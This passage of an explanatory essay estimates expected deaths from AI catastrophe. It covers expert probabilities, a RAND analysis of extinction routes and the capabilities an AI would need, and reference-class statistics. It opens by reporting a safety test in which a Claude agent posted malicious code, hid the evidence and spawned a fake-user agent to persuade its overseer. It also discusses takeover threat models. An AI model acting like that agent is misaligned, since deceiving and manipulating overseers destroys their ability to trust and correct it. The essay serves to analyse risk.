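- Training rewards high scores, and models learn to game the scoring. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his main example, a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code, hid the evidence, and created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the human in charge of the code to accept it.
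- Nobody has a reliable way to control a superintelligence. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working.
- The leading companies have weak security. If one of them paused because its models seemed dangerous, a rival could steal the models and carry on.

Multiplying the one-in-three chance of superintelligence by a 50% chance of losing control of it gives 17%, in line with "significantly more" than 10%. Splitting the estimate into two probabilities makes it easier to dispute, but both are still his judgement.

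Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he works on making AI systems do what people intend. In September 2026, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he considers the risk from existing models low but worries about future systems that improve themselves. He also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. GDN Online notes that he didn't explain how AI would kill everyone.

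*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes an even stronger claim, which is the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, because it would very probably pursue the wrong goals and be too capable to stop.

Hubinger's 10% over a decade is roughly 1% a year. With 8 billion people at risk, that is an expected 80 million deaths a year, more than the roughly 60 million who now die each year from all causes. Christiano's estimate is harder to convert because he doesn't specify a death toll. He calls it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover or soon after. If that means an even chance, and "many" means a million, a 10% takeover risk gives 50,000 expected deaths for the year. If "many" means half of humanity, it gives 200 million.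 The result depends much more on the size of the toll than on his 10%.

### How hard is it to kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND assumed that an AI was trying to cause human extinction and asked whether it could succeed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it for three methods of causing extinction.

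They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed probably wouldn't kill everybody, because people are too spread out.

Engineered pathogens were a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to rebuild the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

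Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Industry can already make such gases, and the amount needed is less than the world's annual plastic production.

The team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he accepts that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

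This is a good argument against assuming that a hostile AI would automatically kill everyone, but it does much less to lower the expected number of deaths. Vermeer's team deliberately considered only extinction. A disease that left 800,000 survivors would still kill 99.99% of humanity, and even one that killed 1% would kill 80 million people.

Christiano's scenario also doesn't need the first of the four conditions. He worries that people might die because AI systems pursuing other goals fail to keep the environment habitable. Humans have unintentionally driven many animals extinct in this way. Side effects are less likely than deliberate killing to reach the last isolated survivors, but by then nearly all of the deaths would already have happened.

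Another objection is that a superintelligence might find methods that three researchers didn't think of. This is plausible but impossible to test, and it could be used to dismiss any physical limit. An AI might also take control without killing many people. In 1940 the Netherlands, with about nine million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed around a thousand. A similarly quick surrender would make an AI takeover easier and its immediate death toll much smaller.

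Other sceptics doubt that an AI would want to harm humanity. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that an AI capable of threatening humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other powerful AIs to fight back. The first argument is weak. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the Toronto lectures that being intelligent and wanting what humans want are "two very different things", and many intelligent people have been cruel. The second argument depends on people controlling those other AIs, which Christiano doubts they can do.

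### Invented probabilities and reference classes

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks numbers like Hubinger's should not influence an estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists facing COVID-19, by contrast, had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from. When a senior researcher says "10%", the public takes it as an expert estimate, but Gold argues that the number comes from personal judgement and that researchers can warn people without it.

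Some of the people who give such numbers partly agree. Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, yet he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given a figure of 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

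The problem is worse for tiny probabilities. A one-in-18-million yearly chance that AI kills all 8 billion people adds about 450 expected deaths a year, enough to raise the low baseline tenfold. A chance of one in 1.6 million raises it a hundredfold. No one could use evidence to tell those two probabilities apart. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises a huge reward in exchange for your wallet, and however little you trust him, he can always name a reward so large that its expected value exceeds the value of your wallet.

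One reply is to start from reference classes, groups of similar past events whose outcomes we know. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several for artificial general intelligence that surpasses humans. Depending on how the classes are combined, they give a chance of human extinction by 2070 of between one in 10,000 and one in six. Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is too large to be a case of Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of a huge loss drives the decision, but that most of the classes don't support a chance of extinction above 50%.

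The table gives the averages for three of the classes. The last column spreads the risk evenly over 50 years and assumes 8 billion deaths:

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a more intelligent newcomer | 6.69% | 0.524% | 840,000 to 11 million |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% | 4.4 to 6.3 million |
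| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0.0054% | 0.00037% | 580 to 8,600 |

The choice of reference class can change the answer more than a thousandfold. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can choose the class that suits it. Each class also has a weakness. For example, the class of inventions contains no extinctions, so its result comes from a statistical assumption made in advance. Under that assumption, even 50 harmless inventions would imply a chance of 0.5 ÷ 51, or about 1%, that the next one causes extinction. Freitas-Groff also extrapolated from existing AI incidents to 8 billion deaths, and calls the result "tenuous".

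The exercise weakens the case for ignoring the risk, because leaving extinction out of an average is the same as giving it a probability of zero, and all of these averages are far too large for that to be harmless. It doesn't justify Hubinger's 10% or any other number. Gold is right that a bare "10%" misleads people. Giving a range with its assumptions is more honest, even if the range runs from hundreds of deaths a year to millions.

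### Disasters left out, capped or included

The next table combines the everyday baselines with two kinds of disaster. The first is an AI-assisted epidemic. Its yearly probability is 0.1%, the experts' estimate with safeguards in place, and its size follows a power law with an *a* of 1.1. The second disaster kills everyone, with a yearly probability of either one in 500,000 (Freitas-Groff's lowest figure spread over 50 years) or one in 100 (roughly Hubinger's).

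| Everyday deaths per year | Yearly chance that AI kills everyone | Disasters left out | Each disaster capped at 1 million deaths | Disasters included in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 500,000 | 50 | 360 | 17,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 10,000 | 80 million |
| 13,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 13,000 | 13,300 | 30,000 |
| 13,000 | 1 in 100 | 13,000 | 23,000 | 80 million |

The figures without disasters are the best guide to how many deaths people will count in a typical year. Even at Hubinger's 1% a year, there is an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without an extinction. The average that includes disasters is more relevant to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it has to spend the money before a disaster happens.

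A cap keeps the least certain part of the estimate, the chance of extinction, from dominating the average. Raising that chance 5,000-fold raises the low-baseline average about 29-fold with a cap, compared with almost 5,000-fold without one. However, a cap also counts a disaster that kills a million people the same as one that kills everyone. It is therefore reasonable for checking how robust an estimate is, but a poor basis for deciding which disasters to prevent.

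A forecaster has to use the same method for the baseline as for the forecast. Suppose the yearly chance that AI kills everyone is one in 500,000 today and rises to one in 50,000 in ten years, while everyday deaths stay at 50 and the epidemic risk doesn't change. The average toll would rise from about 17,000 to about 161,000, or almost tenfold. Comparing the later average with today's 50 recorded deaths would give a 3,200-fold rise, while counting only recorded deaths in both years would probably show no rise.
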